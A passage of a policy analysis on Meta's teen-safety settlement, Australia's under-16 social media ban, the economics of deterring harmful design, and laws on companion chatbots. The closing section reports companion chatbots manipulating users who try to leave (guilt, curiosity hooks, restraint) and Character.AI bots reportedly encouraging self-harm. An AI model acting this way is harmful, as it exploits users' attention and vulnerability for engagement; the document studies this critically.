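It is less certain whether a different default would help more than the time limit. The experiments on adults found a small gain in wellbeing from quitting Facebook but no detectable gain from switching ranking off, so the states' choice to limit time may have better evidence behind it. But for a teenager whose feed shows many posts about self-harm, changing what the feed recommends could matter more than a two-hour limit, because two hours is long enough to see hundreds of such posts.

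If the settlement's two-hour limit for teenagers holds, Meta gains nothing from features that would keep them on its apps longer. It still gains from optimizing for engagement within those two hours, and its incentives for adults don't change.

Other critics worry about the age checks, which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says will be invasive for all users, including adults. To detect children under 13, Meta needs data about them that privacy law would normally stop it from using. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* reports that the attorneys general therefore gave up certain legal claims over that data. Massachusetts says that users won't have to submit government identification. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal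 leaves Meta's underlying data practices in place.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said in an NPR story that some of these changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. AEI treats this as a possible objection, because critics say that a settlement lets officials impose rules that the First Amendment would not let them pass as laws. But Meta had experienced lawyers and could have refused the terms during more than two years of negotiations, and it agreed to them.

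### State laws on addictive feeds

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars companies from using minors' data to personalize their feeds unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year. These laws go further on ranking than the settlement does, since teenagers' feeds would not be personalized by default.

Technology companies have challenged California's law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta agreed to hide them that way in its settlement a year later. The court also allowed individual companies to challenge the rule on feeds separately. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed that November in federal court in California, Meta asks for an injunction against the state. If Meta loses, it may have to turn off personalized feeds for minors in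 California unless their parents consent, which the $18 billion settlement doesn't require.

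## Do minimum-age bans correct the harm?

Meta's settlement with the American states limits how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. Australia has gone further with its Social Media Minimum Age law, which took effect on December 10, 2025, and bars children under 16 from having accounts on most large platforms. The law is meant to keep them away from ranking and autoplay, which it doesn't regulate.

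The early results of Australia's ban are poor. Three months after it took effect, most under-16s were still using the platforms, often because the companies had not checked their ages. The evidence so far is more about enforcement than about whether children benefit from leaving social media.

### How the law works

The law requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the online safety regulator eSafety, lists ten popular services that eSafety considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies have to assess for themselves whether the law applies to them, and a court settles any dispute. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* (2026) reports that online games and standalone messaging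 apps are exempt, and that children and parents face no penalty.

Companies can choose how to check ages, but under eSafety's guidance, asking users to state their age isn't enough. An identity document shows a user's age with fair certainty. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive but imprecise, which is a problem when a platform has to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The law only covers accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

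The maximum penalty was A$54.6 million at first. The government has since doubled it to A$109.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. That is about US$72 million, which Meta takes in roughly every three hours.

### How many children left?

| Finding | How researchers or companies obtained it |
|---|---|
| 4.7 million accounts removed or restricted by mid-January 2026 | Platforms' action on accounts they judged to belong to under-16s |
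| About 70% of children with accounts still had one on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok; about half still had one on YouTube | eSafety survey of 898 parents, late January |
| Children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% | eSafety survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, before the ban and three months after |
| Children using a covered platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5% | Same survey |
| Over 85% of under-16s still used a covered platform every week | University of Newcastle study of 408 people aged 12 to 17, three months after |

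The first figure, reported in *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026), counts accounts, and one child can have several and open new ones. It sounds the most impressive, and ministers have cited such totals as a success, but eSafety itself warned that the number of accounts is not the number of people (Mediaweek, *esafety puts five social platforms on notice*, 2026). The parents in the January survey, whose size Shepparton News gives, may not have known about every account their children had.

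eSafety's survey of children is more useful because it followed the same children over time. Of every 100, 13 had an account before the ban and none three months later. But ten of those 13 had used a covered platform without an account in the previous four weeks, and only three had stopped. Another five children had an account that they hadn't had before.

The independent study by University of Newcastle researchers, published in *The BMJ*, found much the same. Most of the under-16s in that study who still used the platforms did so through their own accounts, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

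### How they kept their accounts

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts to explain why, and they could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate workarounds were less common: 12% had used tricks such as makeup or someone else's ID, 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

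The Newcastle researchers found that platforms had asked only 66% of participants about their age. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, told 정 and 신 (2026) in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* that the most common method was to have participants type in their age.

Some platforms also made their checks easy to beat. eSafety said in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some had encouraged children who had already declared themselves under 16 to try an age check, and that some let children repeat the same check until they passed. Suppose a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five. If the attempts were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds would pass within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The real figure would be lower because software tends to judge the same face similarly each time, but retrying would still improve a child's chances.

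### Time, sleep and wellbeing

Children told eSafety that they used social media as often as before, about three in five of them at least daily. The share who used messaging apps daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as covered by the ban, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly. The ban may not have caused these shifts, because eSafety ran the first survey around the start of the summer holidays and the second in March and April, and the surveys had no comparison group.

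The children reported no significant change in sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing. Jahangir and Scott add that eSafety saw no clear fall in complaints from under-16s about cyberbullying or image-based abuse.

Too few children left social media for this to show that leaving is useless. If 13% of children lost all their accounts and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD, as much as quitting Facebook raised adults' in 2018, the average across all children would rise by only 0.012 SD. A survey of 803 children can't detect a change that small. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva, thought it unrealistic to expect a turnaround in three months, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026).

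Parents became less aware of their children's social media use. Among parents whose children had used it in the previous four weeks, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has worked.

### Enforcement so far

eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026 and expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In September, Parliament strengthened the law, Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) reports. eSafety can now demand documents from platforms and summon current or former employees. On October 19, Communications Minister Anika Wells said she expected the regulator to take all five platforms to court, but it was still preparing its case. She blamed the companies for failing to comply with the law.

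Australia's High Court may strike down the law before anyone can find out how well it works. The court heard challenges to it on November 3, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Reddit and a civil society group are among the challengers. They argue that the ban violates the freedom of political communication, CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports.

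### Other countries

Other governments have moved toward age limits without waiting for Australia's results.

| Place | Limit | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 10, 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Restrictions under 16 | Planned, after a consultation that ran until May 26, 2026 |
| France | Ban under 15 | Blocked by the country's top court |
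| New York State | No personalized feeds or night notifications under 18 without a parent's consent | Law passed in 2024; governor set out the details in July 2026 |

New York's law is an example of the main alternative to a ban, which is to let teenagers keep their accounts and change what the platform may do to them. Internazionale counts Spain and India among the countries that are also legislating. It also says that all 50 US states have introduced limits or regulations, and that many of these measures have run into trouble in court. Wells has also discussed the subject with officials from Malaysia, the Philippines, New Zealand, Canada and Sweden, according to Biometric Update's *Australia prepares legal action against social media platforms over age checks*.

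### Does a ban leave the cause in place?

A minimum-age ban only partly corrects the harm, because it reduces exposure without changing what the company optimizes. Even if every Australian under 16 stopped using TikTok, the company could keep ranking videos by viewing time for everyone else, and teenagers would get the same feed when they turned 16. The delay may still be worthwhile if younger children are more easily harmed, but the ban does nothing for adults.

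A ban that some children evade can also weaken existing protections. A 14-year-old who claims to be an adult to keep an Instagram account may lose the stricter settings of Teen Accounts. A child who watches videos without an account may escape controls a parent had set up.

Australia's government seems to accept that the ban isn't enough. On November 25, 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which takes effect in a year and carries fines of up to 5% of global turnover (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). For Meta, that would be over US$10 billion. Platforms will have to assess the risks of their design every year and notify the regulator before making risky changes, including ones that add potentially addictive features (Goel, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). They must also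 let users choose a feed of accounts they follow. Few people are likely to use that option, just as few use TikTok's feed without profiling. Industry groups say the law is too vague and may lead platforms to remove too much content.

### The case for removing everyone at once

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that it could free a whole age group from the collective trap, in which students wanted to leave TikTok together but not alone, whereas a time limit or a better feed helps one user at a time. A ban also avoids the slow work of proving which feature does harm, and it could help even if ranking isn't the cause.

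eSafety found some signs that the social pressure is easing. The share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow (17.3%, down from 22.6%). These beliefs changed more than use did, possibly because of publicity about the law. If they keep changing, parents may find it easier to refuse, even where platforms do little.

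But the argument depends on most children leaving. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, defended the law by pointing out that minimum drinking ages don't get full compliance either, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026). A 15-year-old who doesn't drink, though, avoids the harm of alcohol even if friends drink, while one who gives up Instagram when friends stay may miss their plans and conversations. One child told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." A half-enforced ban can therefore leave the most obedient children off platforms their friends still use, which is the position the students in the experiment most wanted to avoid.

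### What a ban costs

To exclude children, a platform has to tell them apart from its other users. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users are under 16, and that an age check is wrong 10% of the time for both groups. It would catch 45 of the children but also flag 95 older users, so about two-thirds of the people who then had to prove their age would be old enough to stay. A platform can flag fewer older users by using better software or by checking only accounts that look suspicious, but then it may miss more children.

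Michal Luria and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology and danah boyd of Cornell University argued in October that stricter age checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push young users toward less moderated sites. They want governments to regulate addictive design and data collection instead. Australia's figures give limited support to the concern that young users will move to other sites. Children used several smaller platforms more, but most had no need to switch because they still had access to the big ones.

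Some teenagers also say the ban has hurt them. Three months after it took effect, 65.4% of children said it had had no effect on them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the ban, 43.8% had expected a negative effect, so it has hurt fewer children than expected, though better enforcement could change that. The complaints were mostly about losing touch with people. One teenager felt "more isolated and distant from everyone in my life". Children in remote areas or with relatives overseas may lose more than most, but the survey was too small to examine most such groups separately.

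### What would show that the ban works?

eSafety has scheduled further surveys of the same families for November and December of 2026 and 2027. It also plans to use smartphone tracking, which should measure time online better than children's own estimates. A separate review of the law, led by a government department, has to begin by December 10, 2027.

The ban would count as a correction only if use of the platforms fell sharply and sleep or wellbeing improved more among under-16s than among teenagers just above the limit. The comparison is needed because wellbeing also changes with age and with the school year. If use fell sharply and children felt no better, that would be evidence against the idea that these platforms cause much of teenagers' distress. If use barely falls, the surveys will provide little evidence for or against that idea.

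Even if a ban worked, surveys might not detect the benefit. If every child who had an account gave it up and gained 0.09 SD, the average for all children would rise by about 0.047 SD. By the formula used earlier, a simple experiment would need about 7,000 people in each group to detect that rise, but eSafety's study began with 4,121 children. Following the same children over time makes smaller effects easier to detect, and the plan to add administrative records may help further.

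eSafety both enforces the law and evaluates it, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and academics reviewed the report. So far, the regulator attributes the lack of results mainly to the platforms, and its evidence supports that. But it should say in advance how many children have to leave before the ban has had a fair test, because otherwise it could explain any disappointing result in the same way.

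## When does revenue outweigh the pressure to correct?

Australia's maximum penalty for letting children keep their accounts is tiny compared with Meta's revenue, but whether a penalty changes a product also depends on how likely the company is to pay it, how long it can wait, and how much the harmful design earns.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker applied this kind of reasoning to crime in 1968. In a version for product design, a company that cares only about profit keeps a harmful design as long as

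G > p × F / (1 + r)^T + L

G is the profit the design adds until someone forces the company to stop. F is the penalty, p is the chance that the company has to pay it, T is the number of years before payment, and r is the yearly return the company can earn on the money until then. L is the profit the company loses because users, staff or advertisers leave over the harm. G and L are in today's money.

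Suppose a design adds $1 billion a year in profit, the penalty is $10 billion, and the company can earn 10% a year on its money. If the case takes eight years, the profits over that time are worth $5.33 billion today. The table shows how the expected penalty shrinks.

| Assumption added at each step | Expected penalty in today's money |
|---|---|
| The company is certain to pay at once | $10 billion |
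| It pays after eight years | $4.67 billion |
| Doubt about causes leaves plaintiffs a 40% chance of winning | $1.87 billion |
| Appeals halve the award on average | $0.93 billion |

The company comes out $4.4 billion ahead by keeping the design, unless it would lose at least that much from people leaving. Increasing the penalty alone would change its decision only if the penalty exceeded $57 billion. Resolving the case faster would work nearly as well. If the same case took two years, the design would earn only $1.74 billion in today's money and the expected penalty would be $1.65 billion, so even a modest loss of users would make correcting the design cheaper.

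Delay helps a company less when the penalty is set per violation, because the penalty can then grow while the company waits. An example is New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook knew of the misuse in December 2015, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*, and the judge imposed the penalty almost 11 years later. The jury had found nearly 43.9 million violations, each carrying up to $5,000, for a possible total of $219.5 billion. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports that Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion. The penalty is about seven times what Meta proposed and about a ninth of the possible total, so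 a company can hardly know F in advance. An appeal may still reduce the penalty.

### How large are the penalties?

Meta's main settlement with the states over teenagers' use of its apps is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year. Its profit in the quarter before the settlement was around $16 billion, according to Texas Public Radio, so a year's payment is about ten days' profit. Rossini (2026) calculates in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the total is roughly 1% of the revenue Meta expects over the same decade.

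Investors saw a larger number because Meta recorded most of the cost at once. Meta (2026) reported a settlement charge of $9.89 billion for July to September, which took 43% of the $22.88 billion it would otherwise have had in operating income. Profit was almost 50% below what investors expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), yet the shares rose as much as 7% after the results. Investors had known about the settlement since August, so the rise doesn't measure what they thought of it. But revenue was up 26% on the year before and daily users were up 3%, which suggests that Meta's legal troubles had not yet hurt its business.

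The maximum EU fine for Meta would be about $12 billion, or roughly ten weeks' profit. A company would probably expect a much smaller fine, because the largest so far under the Digital Services Act is €550 million. American precedents were similarly small until recently, except for the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019. The earlier privacy settlements listed by Hong (2026) range from $391.5 million for Google in 2022 to $1.4 billion for Meta in 2024.

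### What these comparisons leave out

The required design changes may cost Meta more than the payments. If they reduced its revenue by just 1%, Meta would lose about $2 billion a year at 2025 levels. Nobody outside the company can yet estimate the real figure well, but in its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) warned investors that the European Commission might require further changes to its less personalized ads, with a "significant negative impact" on European revenue. A costly redesign makes a settlement a more serious punishment, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to resist the redesign until it settles.

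The comparisons also leave out unresolved claims. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* reports that the companies paid Breathitt County, Kentucky, $27 million and that 1,300 other districts are waiting. Paying each of those districts the same amount would cost about $35 billion. That estimate could be too high for the districts, since the companies may have paid extra to avoid the first trial, but it excludes claims from individuals and local governments. The article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $400 billion for the whole industry.

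A small chance of an enormous penalty can also matter more than a likely small one. The four states whose case went to trial wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to AEI. A 6% chance of paying that would have an expected cost of $12 billion, close to the $12.7 billion that Meta guaranteed. Settling would have made financial sense for Meta even if its lawyers thought they would probably win. This is some evidence for the optimists, since the threat of penalties brought limits on teenagers' use that years of publicity had not. Fairplay told Gioino that the penalties still weren't large enough to change how Meta pursues young users.

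### The revenue from scam ads

Meta's internal documents on scam advertising are the best record of a company weighing revenue against harm. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on them in November 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his article. Scam ads are partly a proxy harm because Meta's software treats a click on an ad as a sign of interest, so people who click on scams are likely to see more of them.

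In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that scam ads with higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. They wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Elsewhere they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. At the estimated rate, the higher-risk ads brought in $1 billion in less than eight weeks, so a penalty of that size would not have outweighed the revenue even if it were certain.

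These figures overstate what Meta would lose by removing the ads, because other advertisers would buy some of the space. If Meta bans a scammer who would have paid $10 for a slot and a shoe shop takes it for $9, Meta loses $1. Meta still capped the loss. According to a February document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The team's manager reminded staff of their "specific revenue guardrails".

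Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He denied that Meta acts only when forced, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta's targets give his account some support. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the supposed cap, so either the cap was not strict or Meta expected legitimate ads to replace most of the lost revenue.

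But the plan concentrated on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. The deterrence model predicts this, since penalties there were more likely and would come sooner. People in other countries would have had to wait for protection, although the scams harmed them just as much.

Meta found a way to halve the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content, but it did not sustain the reduction. In a second article, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that Meta earned over $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024 and had calculated that 19% of it came from such content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. At the same sales, that would mean a reduction of about $1.8 billion a year in revenue from banned content. According to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up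 from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### When companies accept a loss

Meta has sometimes accepted lower revenue or less use to reduce a harm. It began charging suspected scammers more to win ad auctions, and Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Facebook also accepted a fall in time spent when it changed its ranking in 2018. Both cases fit the model. Charging scammers more cost Meta little because it earned more from each scam ad it still sold. When Facebook changed its ranking, it feared that people would eventually leave, so it weighed a large L against the lost time.

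Advertisers could make L large by leaving together, but they have had little success. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped buying ads on Facebook as part of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign to get the company to do more about hate speech. Facebook's revenue for July to September still rose 22% from a year earlier, though the pandemic was also pushing businesses to advertise online, so the boycott may have cost more than that figure suggests. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, and it said its hundred largest had supplied only 16% of revenue in the previous quarter. If all hundred had stayed away for a month, Facebook would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue, and less if others bought the space.

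Staff who leave have probably had more influence than boycotting advertisers because Haugen and Béjar gave investigators and courts evidence that made penalties more likely, not because the company struggled to replace them.

### The cost of correcting alone

A company that removes an engaging feature while its rivals keep theirs loses revenue because people use its product less and because some of them switch to a rival. Suppose two apps each earn $10 billion from a feature that harms users. If both remove it, each loses $1 billion. If only one removes it, that company loses $3 billion, $2 billion of which goes to its rival. The table shows one company's earnings in each case.

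| | Rival keeps the feature | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the feature** | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| **Company removes it** | $7 billion | $9 billion |

Removing the feature costs the company $3 billion whatever the rival does. Either company would remove it by itself only if the expected penalty exceeded that amount, but a rule that binds both companies costs each only $1 billion. Regulators can therefore get the same correction with less pressure if they cover the whole industry.

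Meta's *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026) makes the same point about competition, but presents it as a child safety concern: "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." If that is true, a limit on one company sends some of its revenue to the others. Julie Scelfo, founder of the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that Meta's appeal was "all about market share". Rossini also thinks Meta has a clear economic incentive to impose similar costs on its competitors.

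The deal's terms make the market-share explanation less certain. If TikTok and YouTube join, Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion, or about $530 million a year, and has to accept stricter limits. It gains financially only if restrictions on its rivals are worth more to it than those costs. They might be, since the rivals would have to pay too. Meta may also have made the offer to look responsible while expecting the others to refuse. Three days after the deal, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would match it (Swift, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*).

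The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies dealt with the same problem. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, explains that cigarette makers who signed it pay less if they lose market share to companies that didn't, and says Meta's deal works the opposite way. The two deals are alike in that those who sign pay less while rivals stay out. But cigarette makers get the discount only if they actually lose customers, whereas Meta keeps its $5.3 billion even if no teenager switches to TikTok.

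PPC Land's *Meta's teen settlement borrows tobacco's structure and tobacco's flaws* finds that Meta's settlement has one advantage over tobacco's. The states receive more money if they regulate more companies, whereas their tobacco income depends on cigarette sales. The article adds that if the states give a rival softer terms, they have to loosen Meta's to match. This protects Meta from being the only company under strict rules, but one lenient deal with TikTok could weaken the protections on Instagram.

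### Why measured goals crowd out the rest

The deterrence model treats a company as a single person weighing gains against losses, so it can't easily explain why Facebook took 14 months to stop rewarding angry reactions when the fix didn't reduce activity. A 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom helps explain the delay. In it, an employee divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure well. If the employer pays more for the measured task, and working on one task makes the other more tiring, the employee neglects the unmeasured one.

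In a small version of their model, an engineer puts effort e₁ into engagement and e₂ into users' wellbeing. The engineer earns a bonus b for each unit of e₁ and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of e₂. The cost of effort is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂, where the last term means that each task makes the other harder. The engineer does best by choosing

e₁ = (b − 0.5) / 0.75 and e₂ = (1 − 0.5b) / 0.75

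| Bonus for engagement | Effort on engagement | Effort on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the bonus doubles, the engineer does three times as much work on engagement and none on wellbeing, despite caring about users as much as before. Béjar described a bonus of this kind when he testified that Meta tied reviews and pay mostly to user numbers and time spent. Investors put similar pressure on executives. The highlights of Meta's results include daily users, ad impressions and the average price per ad, but no measure of whether users are better off.

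Paying for a wellbeing score as a remedy would mean paying for another proxy. For example, the fall in user reports that Stone cited could mean that there were fewer scams or that people had given up reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages, so users would have had reason to give up.

Holmström and Milgrom suggested paying less for the measured task, or giving the hard-to-measure work to separate people whose pay doesn't depend on that measure. Large platforms already have separate safety teams, but this helps only if those teams can change the product without first showing that revenue will hold up. The manager of Meta's scam team told staff to be cautious because they didn't have that freedom.

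## How have lawmakers and courts responded to companion chatbots?

Most popular companion chatbots sell subscriptions or extras, and several show ads, so their makers, like those of social media feeds, gain when people stay longer and come back more often. American lawmakers have moved faster on companion chatbots than they did on social media. New York and California have passed four laws since 2025, and Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the states. Most of the new rules cover what a chatbot may say, especially to children, and few cover the goals its maker tunes it to achieve.

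### How developers tune a companion

A developer starts with a persona, a written description of the character the model should play, such as a devoted girlfriend who misses the user. Memory lets the chatbot bring up what the user said last week, which makes it harder to switch to a rival with no record of them. The app can also send notifications in the character's name when the user has been away. The developer can also train the model on users' ratings or on how long conversations last.

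Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, described a version of this training in a 2023 paper. The company trained a second model to predict which replies would keep users talking, and used its scores to reject the chatbot's low-scoring replies. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

Suppose someone types "good night" to such a chatbot. One possible reply wishes them sweet dreams and has a 5% chance of getting an answer. Another mentions a secret and has a 60% chance. The app sends the second, although nobody at the company wrote or requested it.

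### What companions reply when people say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. In 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, the companion tried to manipulate the user into staying. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

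The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. In a second experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
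|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Tries to restrain the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People stayed out of curiosity, but they did not enjoy the conversation any more than people who got a neutral goodbye. The reply also did not make them more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested replies by time spent would therefore choose this one, and the number of users who left would show little sign of harm. The harm from clingy or threatening replies is more likely to correct itself, because people notice and resent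 them.

However, a manipulative reply added an average of only about 40 seconds, when each tactic is weighted by how often the apps used it. If people say goodbye in 20% of conversations and 37% of those goodbyes get such a reply, the average conversation grows by three seconds. The participants had only just met their companions, so the effect could be larger for people who are attached to theirs.

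The study also doesn't show that the companies tuned their chatbots to do this. If they had chosen the replies to goodbyes that kept people chatting longest, we would expect the curiosity hook to be the most common. Complaints about leaving too soon were twice as common, even though they held people for less than half as long. Chai, which has published research on training for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps. The models may instead have learned clingy behavior from romantic fiction, though Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid it.

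### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, reprints some of the messages. When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot told him not to talk that way, but added that it would die if it lost him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, and Google in October 2024. That December, a Texas family sued over a 17-year-old with autism who had begun to cut himself. According to press reports, one chatbot had raised self-harm as a way to cope with sadness, and another had suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules.

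Garcia accused the companies of negligence and dangerous design, as plaintiffs had accused Instagram. But Character.AI's own model had generated the messages, so the company couldn't easily blame other users for them, as social networks do under Section 230. It relied on the First Amendment instead. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. She ruled before the parties had presented their evidence.

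The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and similar ones in Texas, Colorado and New York. They promised new safety features for users under 18 and did not disclose any payments. The settlement means no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no higher court will review Conway's ruling.

Character.AI had already gone further than a warning or an optional tool in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban removes the harm, whatever its cause, for any teenager the company correctly identifies. Like Australia's age limit, it leaves the product unchanged for adults and for teenagers who pass as adults. To call the ban a correction, we would need to know how many teenagers still use the chatbots or have moved to other apps.

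### Meta's guidelines and the federal inquiry

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version. Publicity led to a faster response here than it did for feeds, because Meta could delete a few lines from a policy that almost nobody would defend, whereas changing its ranking formula would have affected every user and possibly its revenue.

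On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about how chatbots affect children. It did not send orders to the makers of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika or Chai, four of the five apps that tried to keep users from leaving.

Such orders make companies answer questions but don't require them to change their products. The inquiry doesn't appear to have produced a public report yet. In April 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the agency must not become an all-purpose AI regulator, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* reports that the FTC has since confirmed a broader investigation into the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies may pose to consumers.

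### Which rules limit optimization for engagement?

| Rule | In force | Main requirements | Does it limit optimization for engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's action against Replika | Order in 2023, fine in 2025 | A legal basis for using personal data; effective age checks | No |
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Notices that the chatbot isn't human, every three hours; a protocol for suicidal users | No |
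| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar notices and protocol; break reminders for known minors | No |
| New Mexico's court order against Meta | 2026 | No romantic or sexualized chats with minors | No |
| China's rules on human-like services | July 15, 2026 | Safeguards against dependence; reminders to pause | Yes, in the published draft |
| New York, second law | January 1, 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors | Only if it overrides safety guardrails |
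| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Time limits for minors, with memory and notifications off | Indirectly |
| Federal GUARD Act | Not law | No companions for minors; age verification | No |

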